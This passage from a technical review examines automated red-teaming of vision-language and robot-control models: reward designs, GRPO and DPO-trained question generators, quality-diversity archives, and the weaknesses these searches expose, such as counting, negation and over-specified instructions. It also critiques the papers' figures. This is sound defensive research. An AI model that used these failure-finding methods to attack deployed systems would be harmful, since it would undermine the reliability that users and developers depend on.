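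Without the selection step, the agent reported more failing instructions, but only 62.0% of them were correct, compared with 82.1% with it. If each image contributed at most one instruction, the only count that fits 62.0% is 31 out of 50, which would mean the loop made UGround fail on all 50 images. Selection would then have improved the agent's output almost entirely by removing wrong instructions, which fell from 19 to 7, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 31 to 32.

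These counts are less certain than those for the full agent, because the team may have labelled more than one instruction per image in this experiment. Selection probably helps, but the sample is too small to show whether it helps a little or a lot. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, a 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 37 percentage points.

Both experiments compare versions of the agent that get feedback from the target and keep writing instructions until the target fails, so they can't show whether studying the target's successes helps.

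### The missing baseline

The paper omits an obvious comparison with an open-loop search on the same budget. In that search, GPT-4.1 would write instructions without seeing the target's results, the target would try them, and the same selection step would choose among the failures. The paper's own benchmark suggests that this search would be hard to outperform.

That benchmark is an open-loop test set, on which UGround missed 22.55% of the instructions, or almost four per screenshot, and ShowUI missed about eight per screenshot. If each instruction had the same independent chance of failing, the probability that UGround would miss at least one of 17 instructions for an element would be

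1 − (1 − 0.2255)¹⁷ ≈ 0.99.

The real share of elements must be lower, because misses cluster on the hard ones. The paper doesn't report how many screenshots had at least one miss, but an open loop could plausibly match the agent's inferred yield of 64% of images. The agent may still be worthwhile if it finds failures on elements where ordinary descriptions never expose any, or if it finds failures with fewer calls. Testing either possibility would require a direct comparison.

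Duan and colleagues compared their own generators with two older ones, SINVAD for images and TextFooler for text. With the same budget, theirs found 1.8 to 2.5 times as many confirmed failures. They also counted failures that appear only when a test changes both the image and the text. Their method found 91 to 197 of these per 1,000 calls to the target, 1.3 times as many as when they paired the older generators' outputs in the same way. The ratio is much more informative than the raw count because it shows how much the new generators added.

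Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, did something similar for robot models in a simulator. Their search varies which object the robot must pick up, its position and its orientation, but not the wording of the instruction. After each run, the program retrains a small model that predicts which new scenes will cause failure, and one version scores each candidate scene as

score = α · (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) · (distance from scenes already tried),

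where α starts near zero and rises to at most 0.85, so the search explores widely at first and concentrates on likely failures later. The team compared this with random scenes and with a search for variety alone. In the most favourable case, the success rate of the robot model GR00T-N1.6 was 34.7% on the guided scenes, against 64.4% with a baseline. This is evidence that feedback can help a search, although positions on a table are easier to search systematically than sentences.

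A budget comparison also needs costs, and Jandial's team publishes none, even though cost limited the experiment. In the algorithm, planning and writing each take one GPT-4.1 call per round, so ten rounds need at most 20 calls per element for these two steps. The joint check and the lists of loose matches add a few more, and creating and checking the seeds adds others. The number of calls to the target depends on how many instructions GPT-4.1 writes per round, which the paper doesn't specify.

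### Two small targets

UGround-V1-7B has about 7 billion parameters and ShowUI-2B about 2 billion. Both come from the Qwen2-VL family, according to the UGround page and *ShowUI* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024), so results on the two are not independent tests of the agent.

ShowUI had even been trained on similar descriptions. Its training data included 100 desktop screenshots from OmniAct, one of the two datasets the benchmark draws on. GPT-4o had written extra descriptions of the elements in those screenshots by appearance, position and purpose, such as "Positioned below 'WIND' and next to 'PRESSURE'" for a box in a weather program. Any overlap between those screenshots and the test images should have made it harder for the agent to find instructions that ShowUI fails, so it can't explain the agent's high success rate.

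Both targets also score far below the 93.17% that Yu and colleagues list for GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro. A stronger target would probably lower the agent's yield, and it could lower its precision as well. Let v be the share of generated instructions that are valid, r the rate at which the target fails valid ones, and u the rate at which invalid ones produce a click outside the box. Before selection, the precision is

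v·r / (v·r + (1 − v)·u).

Suppose 90% of the instructions are valid and 90% of the invalid ones lead to a click outside the box. If the target fails 40% of the valid instructions, 80% of the apparent failures are real. If a better target fails only 5% of them, the share drops to 33%, even though GPT-4.1 writes instructions as well as before. In general, the better the target, the larger the share of apparent failures that come from bad instructions and that the selection step has to remove.

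## Can a generator be trained to find a model's weak points?

The generator in Jandial's Diagnosis Agent never changes. The agent stores what it learns about the target in a prompt and starts afresh on each screenshot. If a target keeps failing on instructions that mention two neighbouring buttons, the agent has to rediscover this on the next screenshot.

The alternative is to update the generator's weights so that the kinds of question that exposed a mistake become more likely on every later image. Perez and colleagues did this for chatbots in 2022, and two systems from 2026 do it for questions about photographs. Jain and colleagues give their generator a numerical reward for each question it writes. *FuzzingRL*, by Xu and colleagues, compares pairs of questions and trains the generator to favor the one that the target answered incorrectly. Both systems require a generator with open weights,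 but the tester only needs to see the target's answers.

### The reward

For each photograph, the generator in Jain's system writes a short list of questions in one pass, so that each question can differ from the ones before it. The target answers them. A judge, which is a larger VLM that reasons in writing before it decides, then gives two verdicts on each question: V = 1 if the question is valid, and C = 1 if the answer is correct. The reward is

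R = D · V · (1 − C) − P

where D measures how different the question is from earlier ones and P is a penalty for invalid questions. Because the first three terms are multiplied together, a question earns something only if it is valid, fairly new and too hard for the target. A valid question that the target answers correctly earns nothing, and an invalid one loses points. So when the generator can't find a mistake, an ordinary question pays better than a trick question.

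D has two parts, one for meaning and one for form:

δ_meaning = 1 − max cos(e(q), e(q′))

δ_form = 1 / (1 + n)

Here e(q) is a vector that represents the question's meaning, and q′ ranges over the questions about the same image that the target has already got wrong. The cosine is close to 1 when two questions mean nearly the same thing. The number n counts how often the question's first two words, such as "How many", already appear as an opening in a memory bank for the whole dataset. With scale factors s and p, the full reward is

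R = s · (δ_meaning + δ_form) · V · (1 − C) − p · (1 − V)

In an invented example with s = 0.5 and p = 1, a photograph shows four cups on a kitchen shelf. The generator produces the question "How many cups are on the shelf?" and the target's answer is three, so V = 1 and C = 0. The most similar question that the target has already failed on this photograph is "How many plates are on the table?", with a cosine of 0.6, so δ_meaning is 0.4. The memory bank holds four questions that begin with "How many", so δ_form is 1/5 = 0.2. The reward is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3.

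Suppose the generator had instead asked "Which cup is nearest the window?" and the target had answered wrongly. With a cosine similarity of 0.3 and a new opening, the reward would be 0.5 × (0.7 + 1) = 0.85. If the target answered either question correctly, the reward would be 0. "What is inside the closed cupboard?" would score −1 because the photograph doesn't show the inside of the cupboard.

The count n never falls. Once the bank holds 99 questions that begin with "How many", δ_form is 0.01 for the next one. The generator therefore gets less and less reward for exposing the same mistake as training goes on, although the target is still as bad at counting.

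### From rewards to weights

Jain's team updates the generator with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek's researchers developed for a mathematics model. For one image, the generator writes G alternative outputs. Each output gets a reward, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages by comparing them with the group's average:

A_g = (R_g − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

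If four outputs contain one question each and earn the rewards from the kitchen example, 0.3, 0.85, 0 and −1, the rewards have a mean of 0.0375 and a standard deviation of 0.672. The advantages are 0.39, 1.21, −0.06 and −1.54. Training makes the wording of the first two outputs more likely and that of the invalid question much less likely. If all four outputs had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from that image. This could become a serious problem with a target that rarely errs, since most groups would contain no failures.

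The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

J = E[ (1/G) Σ_g (1/|y_g|) Σ_t ( min(r_t A_g, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_g) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) ]

where |y_g| is the length of output g in tokens (words or parts of words), and r_t is the new probability of token t divided by its old probability. The clipping limits how much the generator gains from a large change in one update. The last term penalises the generator π for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. The paper prints r_t upside down, with the old probability on top. Taken literally, that would make the best questions less likely, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

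### Results against other generators

The team sampled 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was both generator and target, and Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking was the judge during training. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the final scores. It is an imperfect judge, but it was not used in training, so the generator could not learn to exploit its particular errors.

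The comparison included four other ways of producing questions. Zero-shot prompting uses the generator without further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on questions from existing benchmarks of VLM weaknesses. Expert iteration runs for five rounds, and in each one the generator writes questions, the judge picks out the real failures, and the generator trains on those. ConMe, the two-round method mentioned earlier, changes only the generator's prompt.

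The last column of the table shows the number of valid failures per 100 questions written, which is the share of valid questions multiplied by the failure rate. Variety of openings is an entropy score for the first two words of the questions, and is low when most questions begin the same way.

| Method | Valid questions (%) | Failure rate (%) | Variety of openings | Skills covered | Valid failures per 100 questions |
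|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.73 | 32.20 | 0.30 | 87 | 27 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.86 | 37.02 | 0.23 | 89 | 31 |
| Expert iteration | 88.37 | 38.36 | 0.19 | 94 | 34 |
| ConMe | 76.63 | 39.89 | 0.30 | 93 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.44 | 47.58 | 0.53 | 131 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.70 | 50.73 | 0.57 | 122 | 44 |

Reinforcement learning raised the failure rate by about 15 percentage points over the untrained generator. ConMe achieved half that increase without changing the weights, but it also wrote the most invalid questions and produced fewer failures per 100 questions than expert iteration. Reinforcement learning produced about six more failures per 100 questions than expert iteration, the next-best method, which is a real but modest improvement.

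GRPO's contribution to the improvement is hard to determine because the comparison with expert iteration changes both the learning method and the aim. Expert iteration also updates the weights, but its filter, as the team describes it, has no term for variety. The ConMe comparison has a different weakness, which is that it uses a model with 3 billion parameters to infer from a few answers what is difficult for the target, whereas Jandial's team used GPT-4.1 for this. Neither of the 2026 papers compares a small trained generator with a strong prompted one that sees the target's answers and has the same budget.

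Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with better targets. The same small generator, trained anew for each target, reached a failure rate of 44.55% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 29.37% against Qwen3-VL-8B, and a larger generator did better against both. They write that the lead over expert iteration grows with larger targets, but the small generator's lead was 9 points against the 3B target, 16 against the 7B and 6 against the 8B, which is also the newest of the three.

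To count the skills each method covers, a VLM lists the skills that each question requires, a clustering program groups them into topics, and a language model then renames, merges or splits the topics. The count leaves out skills with 20 or fewer questions. The trained generator covered 36 skills that no other method did, such as threat assessment and path tracking. But ordinary fine-tuning on old benchmarks also had 17 such skills, and another version of the paper reports 11 exclusive skills for reinforcement learning, not 36. These counts support the claim that the trained generator covers a wider range of skills, but they don't show that 36 previously unknown weaknesses exist.

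Training made the questions slightly more complicated, raising the average from 3.06 skills per question to 3.30. The team's example asks for a traffic light that is directly left of a train and also south-west of a stop sign. This seems to conflict with the judge's rules, which require each question to be non-compositional, meaning that it shouldn't combine several questions in one. The question also begins "What traffic light", and it is unclear what a good answer would look like.

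### A higher failure rate from a worse search

The most informative experiment in the paper removes parts of the reward.

| Reward | Valid questions (%) | Failure rate (%) | Variety of openings | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.44 | 47.58 | 0.53 | 131 |
| Without the penalty for invalid questions | 75.82 | 47.47 | 0.56 | 118 |
| Without the form term | 87.18 | 56.54 | 0.19 | 118 |
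| Without either variety term | 89.67 | 66.70 | 0.16 | 105 |

With both variety terms removed from the reward, the target failed two-thirds of the valid questions, the highest failure rate in the table. The questions were also more often valid than under any other reward, so invalid questions don't explain the result. The generator kept producing a few forms of question that the target handles poorly, such as those that begin with "How many".

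The first 50 of these questions show that the target is bad at counting, and the next thousand add very little. The generator also no longer produces questions about materials, signs or people's actions, so any weakness there stays hidden. Perez's team saw the same narrowing when their generator settled on the word "invisible". As in any closed-loop search, the 66.70% failure rate doesn't estimate the target's reliability. The same frozen model failed only 32.20% of the untrained generator's questions.

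The collapse was mainly in the form of the questions. Even without the variety terms, the generator covered 105 skills, more than any of the four alternatives in the first table, and its questions were only slightly less varied in meaning than those produced with the complete reward. A developer who wants many examples of one known weakness, perhaps to fix it through training, might prefer the repetitive search, but the complete reward is better for finding out what the weaknesses are.

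The term for meaning did little to prevent the collapse on its own, probably because "How many cups are there?" and "How many buses are there?" have different embeddings although they test the same ability. The term for form prevented the collapse, but only when it used the right number of opening words. When it used only the first word, the generator swapped "What" for "How" and kept the rest of the structure, and the failure rate went back up to 63.98%. Two words worked best, and with four the variety of openings dropped again, to 0.32.

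The generator also covered more skills when it asked more questions about each image. It covered 71 skills with one question per image, 131 with two and 153 with four, while the failure rate fell from 49.41% to 47.58% and then 42.79%. (The paper's text states that two questions gave the highest failure rate, but its table shows that one question did.) Some of the growth in skills may be an artefact, because more questions will push more skills over the threshold of 20.

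Questions about numbers and actions were common early in training and then declined, while questions about cultural symbols and physical relationships appeared late. The variety terms probably explain this shift too, because they reduce the reward for repeated counting questions. This is a simpler explanation than Jain and colleagues' suggestion that the generator moves away from subjects on which the target is more robust. The target's weights are frozen, so it can't have become better at counting.

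### Learning from pairs

In *FuzzingRL*, Xu and colleagues vary the questions by combining 24 abilities, including colour, counting, occlusion, reading text and recognising someone's intention, with the eight question styles mentioned earlier, for 192 combinations. One style adds a plausible but unsupported hint to test whether the target relies on the hint instead of the picture. Another asks the target to imagine that objects have been added or removed.

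The generator is Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the target is Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Training begins with ordinary supervised learning on synthetic questions, some covering every combination in the grid and others pairing each ability with one suitable style. After that, each round has four steps:

1. For one image and one ability, the generator writes several questions in different styles.
2. The target answers them.
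3. GPT-4o, with people deciding the uncertain cases, scores each question 1 if the target was wrong, 0 if it was right and −1 if the image doesn't contain the answer.
4. The question with the highest score and the one with the lowest become a training pair.

Suppose the image shows a car park and the ability is counting. The question "How many cars are there here?" scores 0 because the target answers it correctly. Asking how many there would be if 20 more cars like the leftmost one arrived scores 1 because the target gives a wrong total. "How many cars are parked behind the photographer?" scores −1 because it is unanswerable. The generator is then trained to prefer the question about 20 extra cars to the one about the cars behind the photographer.

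Keeping the image and the ability fixed within a pair is sensible because the two questions then differ mostly in style and wording. If a pair could combine a question about a crowded street with one about a single apple, the generator might learn only that crowded streets are hard.

The update uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no numerical reward, only the order of the two questions. Call the preferred question q⁺ and the other one q⁻. DPO calculates how far the generator π has moved towards q⁺, compared with a frozen copy π_ref from before the rounds began:

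Δ = [log π(q⁺) − log π(q⁻)] − [log π_ref(q⁺) − log π_ref(q⁻)]

It then minimises the loss −log σ(βΔ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start, the generator and its copy are identical, so Δ = 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of q⁺ relative to q⁻, then Δ = log 2 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to −log(2/3) ≈ 0.41. As in Jain's system, an extra term discourages the generator from moving too far from its starting point.

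The loss doesn't reward variety. The generator must write a question for every ability, so it can't write only counting questions, but it could still end up using one style for each ability. The team measures variety as the share of questions about an image that aren't duplicates, so a generator with one fixed template for each of the 24 abilities would still score 100%.

Over four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%. More training lowered it further, but the questions began to lose their effect on other models, so the team stopped at four rounds.

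### Problems with the headline comparison

Xu's team also compares question generators in a table that makes the gain look larger. The fooling rate, another name for the failure rate, is 0% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 34.47% after *FuzzingRL*. But the same table shows that all of the untrained model's questions were unanswerable, so targets had no valid questions to fail and the failure rate is undefined, not zero. The jump from 0% mostly shows that the model learned to write usable questions, which the supervised stage is designed to teach. The fair baseline for the later rounds is the 13% failure rate after supervised training.

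The table also includes larger generators, but they were not given instructions about the eight styles. In a second table, with those instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rises from 6.71% to 14.67% and GPT-4o from 7.59% to 9.62%. This reduces the trained generator's lead over the next-best generator from about 27 points to about 20.

It is also unclear which model these figures describe. According to the paper, the team measured all the fooling rates on GPT-4o. But three of them match, to two decimal places, accuracies that the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

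| Question generator | Fooling rate, said to be on GPT-4o (%) | Accuracy given for Qwen2.5-VL-32B (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B without style instructions | 6.71 | 93.29 | 100.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with style instructions | 14.67 | 85.33 | 100.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after *FuzzingRL* | 34.47 | 65.53 | 100.00 |

Three matches are too many to be a coincidence. A separate table gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 83.86% on the trained generator's questions, which is a failure rate of about 16%, less than half of 34.47%. The most likely explanation is that the comparison tables are mislabeled and show results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

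If so, the trained generator had an advantage, because it was tested on the same model it was trained against. That is fair for a tool meant to find the faults of one particular model. The claim about GPT-4o would then have much less support, because the paper would contain no GPT-4o results for the untrained generators to show how much of the 16% is due to training. It is still a good result that, against Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a trained model with 7 billion parameters produced more than twice the failure rate of an untrained one ten times its size.

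### The failures they found

Both searches found failures in counting, spatial relationships and negation. In *FuzzingRL*, accuracy dropped sharply when there were more than five objects to count. Targets were also biased toward answering "yes", so turning a choice between two options into a yes/no question could change the answer. Asking which object was "closer to the camera" instead of "closer to you" sometimes changed the answer too. Questions that added hypothetical objects, like the 20 extra cars, often led to a wrong total even though the sum is easy for a person.

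Jain and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of three target models. All three targets struggled with anatomical recognition and with questions that required them to exclude something. In the other version of the paper, all three had failure rates between 55% and 60% on logos. Negation was mainly a weakness of the smallest model, which failed more than 55% of negation questions, compared with under 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But Qwen3-VL-8B, the newer model, did worse than the older 7B model on questions that need specialist knowledge, failing 50.0% of them compared with 40.9%.

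Few of these findings would have surprised a specialist. Jain and colleagues list counting and spatial reasoning as known problems of VLMs in their abstract, and *PARC* had measured the damage from negation a year earlier. In *FuzzingRL*, several of the recurring failures closely match styles the team had put into the grid, such as hypothetical changes and paraphrase. The training usefully showed which of these styles work best on a particular model, but a search over a fixed grid is unlikely to uncover a kind of failure that its designers hadn't thought of. Jain's generator has no such list, so it is better placed to find new kinds of failure.

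### Old targets and newer generators

These generators were all trained against open-weight models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Xu's team also tried the finished questions on the proprietary models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which date from 2024. Jain and colleagues leave larger proprietary models to future work. Neither paper therefore shows that a generator can find enough mistakes in a current frontier model to learn from them.

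The nearest thing to such a test comes from Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their targets include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they don't train a model to write questions. Their program picks from a fixed catalogue of edits, such as adding irrelevant context, citing a supposed authority or putting stickers on the image's background. It treats each combination of edits as an arm of a slot machine, or bandit, and tries to learn which arm produces the most hallucinations, meaning answers that the image or the facts don't support. After t steps, it picks the combination i with the largest value of

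μ_i + c √(ln(t + 1) / n_i)

where μ_i is the average hallucination score so far, n_i is the number of times the program has tried that combination, and c sets how much it favours combinations that it has rarely tried.

With edited inputs, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2%, so simple edits still affect a fairly recent model. But the edits also made the average prompt about 17 times longer, and part of the increase may come from models doing worse with long prompts.

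Learning plays only a small part in this search. For each type of question, the default settings try 1,024 combinations once each on four examples, for a total of 4,096 edited examples. The search then uses the bandit formula to choose combinations for only 16 more steps, which cover 64 edited examples. In practice, Zhou and colleagues mostly pick the best of many random combinations, then check the top three on more data.

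Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, train an image editor by rewarding it for adding distractions that make a VLM answer wrongly. An edit earns no reward if it changes the objects that the question is about. The program checks this by comparing those parts of the image before and after the edit. The VLM then trains on the edited images, and training alternates between the two models. The check doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it works only because the question and its answer stay the same.

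Changing the reward might help with new questions. In *Ask-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) train a model to write mathematics problems, without images. They point out that making a single model fail takes no skill, because an impossible problem will do it. Their generator therefore succeeds only if exactly one of two solvers of different ability gets the answer right. A third model works out the reference answer three times, and the problem counts only if all three attempts agree. Meeting these conditions is much harder than causing a failure, and the best model they tested succeeded in only 44.9% of sessions.

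The same rule could apply to photographs. If one VLM answers a question correctly and the target doesn't, the question is probably answerable, so the rule wouldn't reward the generator for writing nonsense. But it would discard every question that both models get wrong, including questions that expose the weaknesses Jain's team found in all three of its targets.

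## How does a search find many kinds of failure instead of repeating one?

A search that aims only for failures has good reason to repeat itself. Suppose a generator writes instruction i with probability πᵢ, and that instruction makes the target fail with probability rᵢ. The expected failure rate is

Σᵢ πᵢ rᵢ

and it is highest when the generator writes nothing except the instruction with the largest r. Imagine ten kinds of instruction, nine that make the target fail 80% of the time and one that does so 85% of the time. A generator that uses all ten equally has a failure rate of 80.5%. If it repeats the last kind forever, it gets 85%, but it stops finding the other nine.

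Training can narrow a model's output even without such a difference, because outputs that earn a reward early become more likely and crowd out the rest. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) reports this for VLMs trained with GRPO to solve problems. They settle on a few strategies and drop the others, so sampling more answers doesn't help when those strategies fail. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) gives an extreme example from text models. A generator trained to attack GPT-2-xl without a variety term in its reward collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, including "would you would would you would you".

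The variety terms that Jain and colleagues used are one remedy. Another is to divide the space of possible tests so that the search has to look in many parts of it. Much of this work concerns the vision-language-action (VLA) models that control robots. A simulator can check whether the robot completed the task, so the search doesn't need a model to judge success. But every test takes a full simulated run, and usually several, so repetition wastes a lot of computing time.

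VLA models are also likely to be sensitive to wording because the instructions they are trained on vary so little. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited several widely used training sets in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* and found that many rely on highly repetitive instructions. LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks, has just one instruction per task.

### Keeping the most varied batch

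Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, look for instructions that the robot should be able to carry out, that make it fail, and that differ from each other. In their notation, R is the robot's success rate on an instruction and Div is the variety of the whole set. The search tries to minimise

Σᵢ R(cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

over feasible instructions c₁ to c_N. It runs in rounds:

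1. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene, a short task name such as "turn_off_light" and a request for challenging instructions.
2. It writes five sets of instructions, and the program keeps the set with the greatest variety, as measured by embeddings from CLIP.
3. The robot tries each instruction in that set from various starting positions.
4. The instructions that failed go into the next prompt as examples.

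The paper's formula for variety averages the similarity between instructions, so maximising it would select the least varied set. The paper's text shows that the team meant to select the most varied one.

The main target was 3D-Diffuser, a robot model with about 200 million parameters. On CALVIN, a benchmark with 27 tasks and instructions from human volunteers, its success rate was about 90% on the original instructions, 67% on GPT-4o's rephrasings and 53% on the instructions from the search. On RLBench, whose original instructions come from templates, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%.

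The largest drop in the paper, on RLBench, came from the first round alone, before GPT-4o had seen any failures. It is probably due more to the robot having only ever received template sentences than to the search. The 3% success rate is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o is told to write feasible instructions but no later step checks that they are feasible.

The method increases variety, but mostly in wording. Its instructions for a task shared fewer word sequences with each other than the original instructions or the rephrasings did, while their embeddings were about as similar. This is expected of instructions that ask for the same thing in different ways.

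Its weakness is that the program compares instructions only within a round. Ten instructions can differ from each other and still share the style of the previous ten, and the failed examples in the prompt make this more likely.

### An archive with a place for each style

Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms, avoids repeating one kind of failure by keeping the best solution of each kind instead of the best solutions overall. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robot instructions in a method called Q-DIG.

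Q-DIG stores instructions in an archive with eight cells, one for each style of wording. The styles are step-by-step instructions, uncommon vocabulary, a tone suited to a human listener, adverbs, needless detail about the movement, wordiness, slang, and references to senses that the robot may not have. The search starts from the task's original instruction and repeats four steps:

1. The program picks an instruction from a filled cell.
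2. GPT-4o sees the scene, the instruction and a target style, and writes new versions in that style. As in Karnik's method, it writes five sets, and the program keeps the most varied.
3. The robot tries each new instruction several times in the simulator, and GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, decides which style the instruction really has.
4. The new instruction goes into the cell for that style if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the instruction already there.

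The score is not the failure rate p but

J = p(1 − p)

which is the variance of a result that is either success or failure. An instruction that fails half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum. One that fails 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and one that always fails scores 1.0 × 0 = 0. Ranking by raw failure rate would reverse this order.

This invented example shows three updates for the task of picking up a Coke can, with ten runs per instruction.

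| Style | Failures and score of stored instruction | New instruction | Failures and score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 9 of 10, 0.09 | Carefully pick up the Coke can | 5 of 10, 0.25 | Replaces the stored one |
| Wordiness | 4 of 10, 0.24 | Proceed to effect the elevation of the Coke can | 10 of 10, 0 | Rejected |
| Slang | Empty cell | Grab that Coke | 0 of 10, 0 | Stored |

Srikanth's team distrusts instructions on which the robot always fails. The robot may be fragile, but the instruction may also describe a different task, refer to something that isn't there, or be so strange that nobody would use it. If the robot sometimes succeeds, the task is at least possible with that wording.

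However, the score also discards some of the worst real failures. The "hot plate" instruction from Watts and Cui is an ordinary phrase with a 2% success rate, but it would score only 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02, the same as an instruction that fails in 2% of trials. Occasional success also doesn't prove that an instruction is valid, because a robot that ignores language will sometimes succeed whatever the instruction. Srikanth's team reduced this problem by using LIBERO-Goal, in which ten tasks start from the same scene, so the image alone doesn't reveal the task.

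The team compared Q-DIG with Karnik's method and with plain rephrasing by GPT-4o. In the table, variety of wording is one minus the average overlap in word sequences. The last three rows show how often robots succeeded on two held-out instructions per task, before any further training.

| Measure | Rephrasing | Embodied Red Teaming | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles covered, LIBERO-Goal (%) | 36.3 | 32.5 | 97.2 |
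| Styles covered, SimplerEnv (%) | 38.8 | 32.5 | 91.3 |
| Variety of wording, LIBERO-Goal | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Variety of wording, SimplerEnv | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| Success of OpenVLA-OFT (%) | 90.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Success of π0.5 (%) | 90.7 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Success of GR00T N1.6 (%) | 28.2 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

On the original instructions, the three robot models succeeded 97.4%, 96.8% and 77.0% of the time. Q-DIG's instructions lowered success about as much as Embodied Red Teaming's for the first two models, but clearly less for the third, GR00T. Even plain rephrasing lowered GR00T's success more than Q-DIG's instructions did. These results fit Q-DIG's objective, which avoids total failure.

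On LIBERO-Goal, Q-DIG covered almost all eight styles, while the other two methods covered fewer than three. But Q-DIG was the only method that aimed for these styles, and GPT-4o sorted the instructions into styles both during the search and in the final comparison. The three methods were about equally varied when measured by shared word sequences, which doesn't depend on the eight styles. Q-DIG did produce more varied sentence embeddings, so its advantage doesn't come only from the team's choice of styles.

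Coverage also counts filled cells, not failures. An instruction can fill an empty cell even if the robot always follows it, like "Grab that Coke" in the example. In practice, one of the four Q-DIG instructions that the team later tried on a real robot had succeeded in all ten simulated runs. So 97.2% coverage doesn't mean that the robot has a weakness in nearly every style.

The archive also doesn't show that a style causes the failures in its cell, since an instruction with an adverb may fail because of its verb. Like the grid in *FuzzingRL*, it has no cell for a kind of failure that nobody has listed. Srikanth's team took five styles from earlier work and added three after looking at instructions that had made robots fail.

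### Training for many ways to fail

*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) presents DAERT, a method that doesn't use a list of styles. DAERT trains the generator by reinforcement learning but changes how it values a partly written instruction.

According to Failure First's *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, a web article about the paper, DAERT averages over the possible continuations instead of favouring the best one. Suppose one opening has ten continuations, one that always makes the robot fail and nine that never do, and another opening has ten that each cause failure 90% of the time. A search that ranks openings by their best continuation puts the first ahead, 1.0 to 0.9. The averages are 0.1 and 0.9, so DAERT ranks the second higher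 and has ten continuations likely to cause failure.

*Failure First* reports that DAERT's instructions lowered the average success of the robot model π0 on LIBERO from 93.33% to 5.85%, and that of OpenVLA from 76.50% to 6.25%. The rewritten instructions in *LIBERO-Plus* had lowered OpenVLA's success only to 26.8%.

A failure shows fragility only if the rewritten instruction still describes the same task. According to Failure First, DAERT applies three filters. It rejects text in the wrong format, such as text that starts with "Rewrite:". It requires a similarity of at least 0.6 to the original instruction, as scored by a model that compares two sentences. It also limits instructions to 50 words, so that the generator can't succeed through length alone.

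These filters can accept instructions that add requirements to the original task, because none of them checks for added conditions. Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, an entry in a catalogue of model vulnerabilities, includes three examples. One turns "Put the milk in the basket" into an instruction to retrieve the carton, orient it correctly for insertion and lower it gently without disturbing anything else on the floor. Another asks the robot to centre a bowl precisely on a plate, which the original didn't require. A sentence can keep the original goal and gain three new conditions while remaining similar to the original.

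The additions probably don't make the failures false, though. LIBERO's success test checks whether the goal was met, such as whether the milk is in the basket, so a robot that put it there clumsily should still pass. Failure First describes robots that hesitated or knocked the carton over, which is a failure under either instruction. The drop therefore seems to reflect real fragility to long, over-specified requests rather than to different ways of saying the same thing. Some of the drop could also come from details that don't match the scene, which a similarity score of 0.6 would not reliably catch.

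For comparison, *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva et al., 2026) reports that human-written paraphrases lowered the success of VLA models by nearly 20%. The two results are compatible, because a search for the worst instructions should lower success more than ordinary rephrasing does.

The published examples may also lack variety. Two of the three begin with "Retrieve", two end with a warning not to disturb any other objects, and all three spell out movements that the original left to the robot. Three examples are too few to judge a method, but they suggest that a generator can vary its wording a great deal while staying within what Srikanth's team would call one or two styles.

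### Failures as combinations of conditions

A search can also divide the space by concept instead of by style of wording. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes each test as a set of named concepts, such as a barrier, a cyclist or fog. The paper's system, Revelio, mostly varies the picture. In its driving tests, the question is always the same, and the target has to choose between stopping, slowing down and continuing.

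A failure mode is a set of concepts for which the target is wrong on at least 60% of the pictures that contain them. With 30 driving concepts, there are 2³⁰ possible sets, or about a billion, although many are physically impossible. Revelio is limited to 1,000 calls to the target, which it uses to test 200 sets with five pictures each.

Its first method is a beam search, which starts with single concepts, keeps the best few and adds one concept at a time. To avoid keeping several versions of the same failure, it scores each set C as

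V(C) = f(C) − λ · max J(C, C′)

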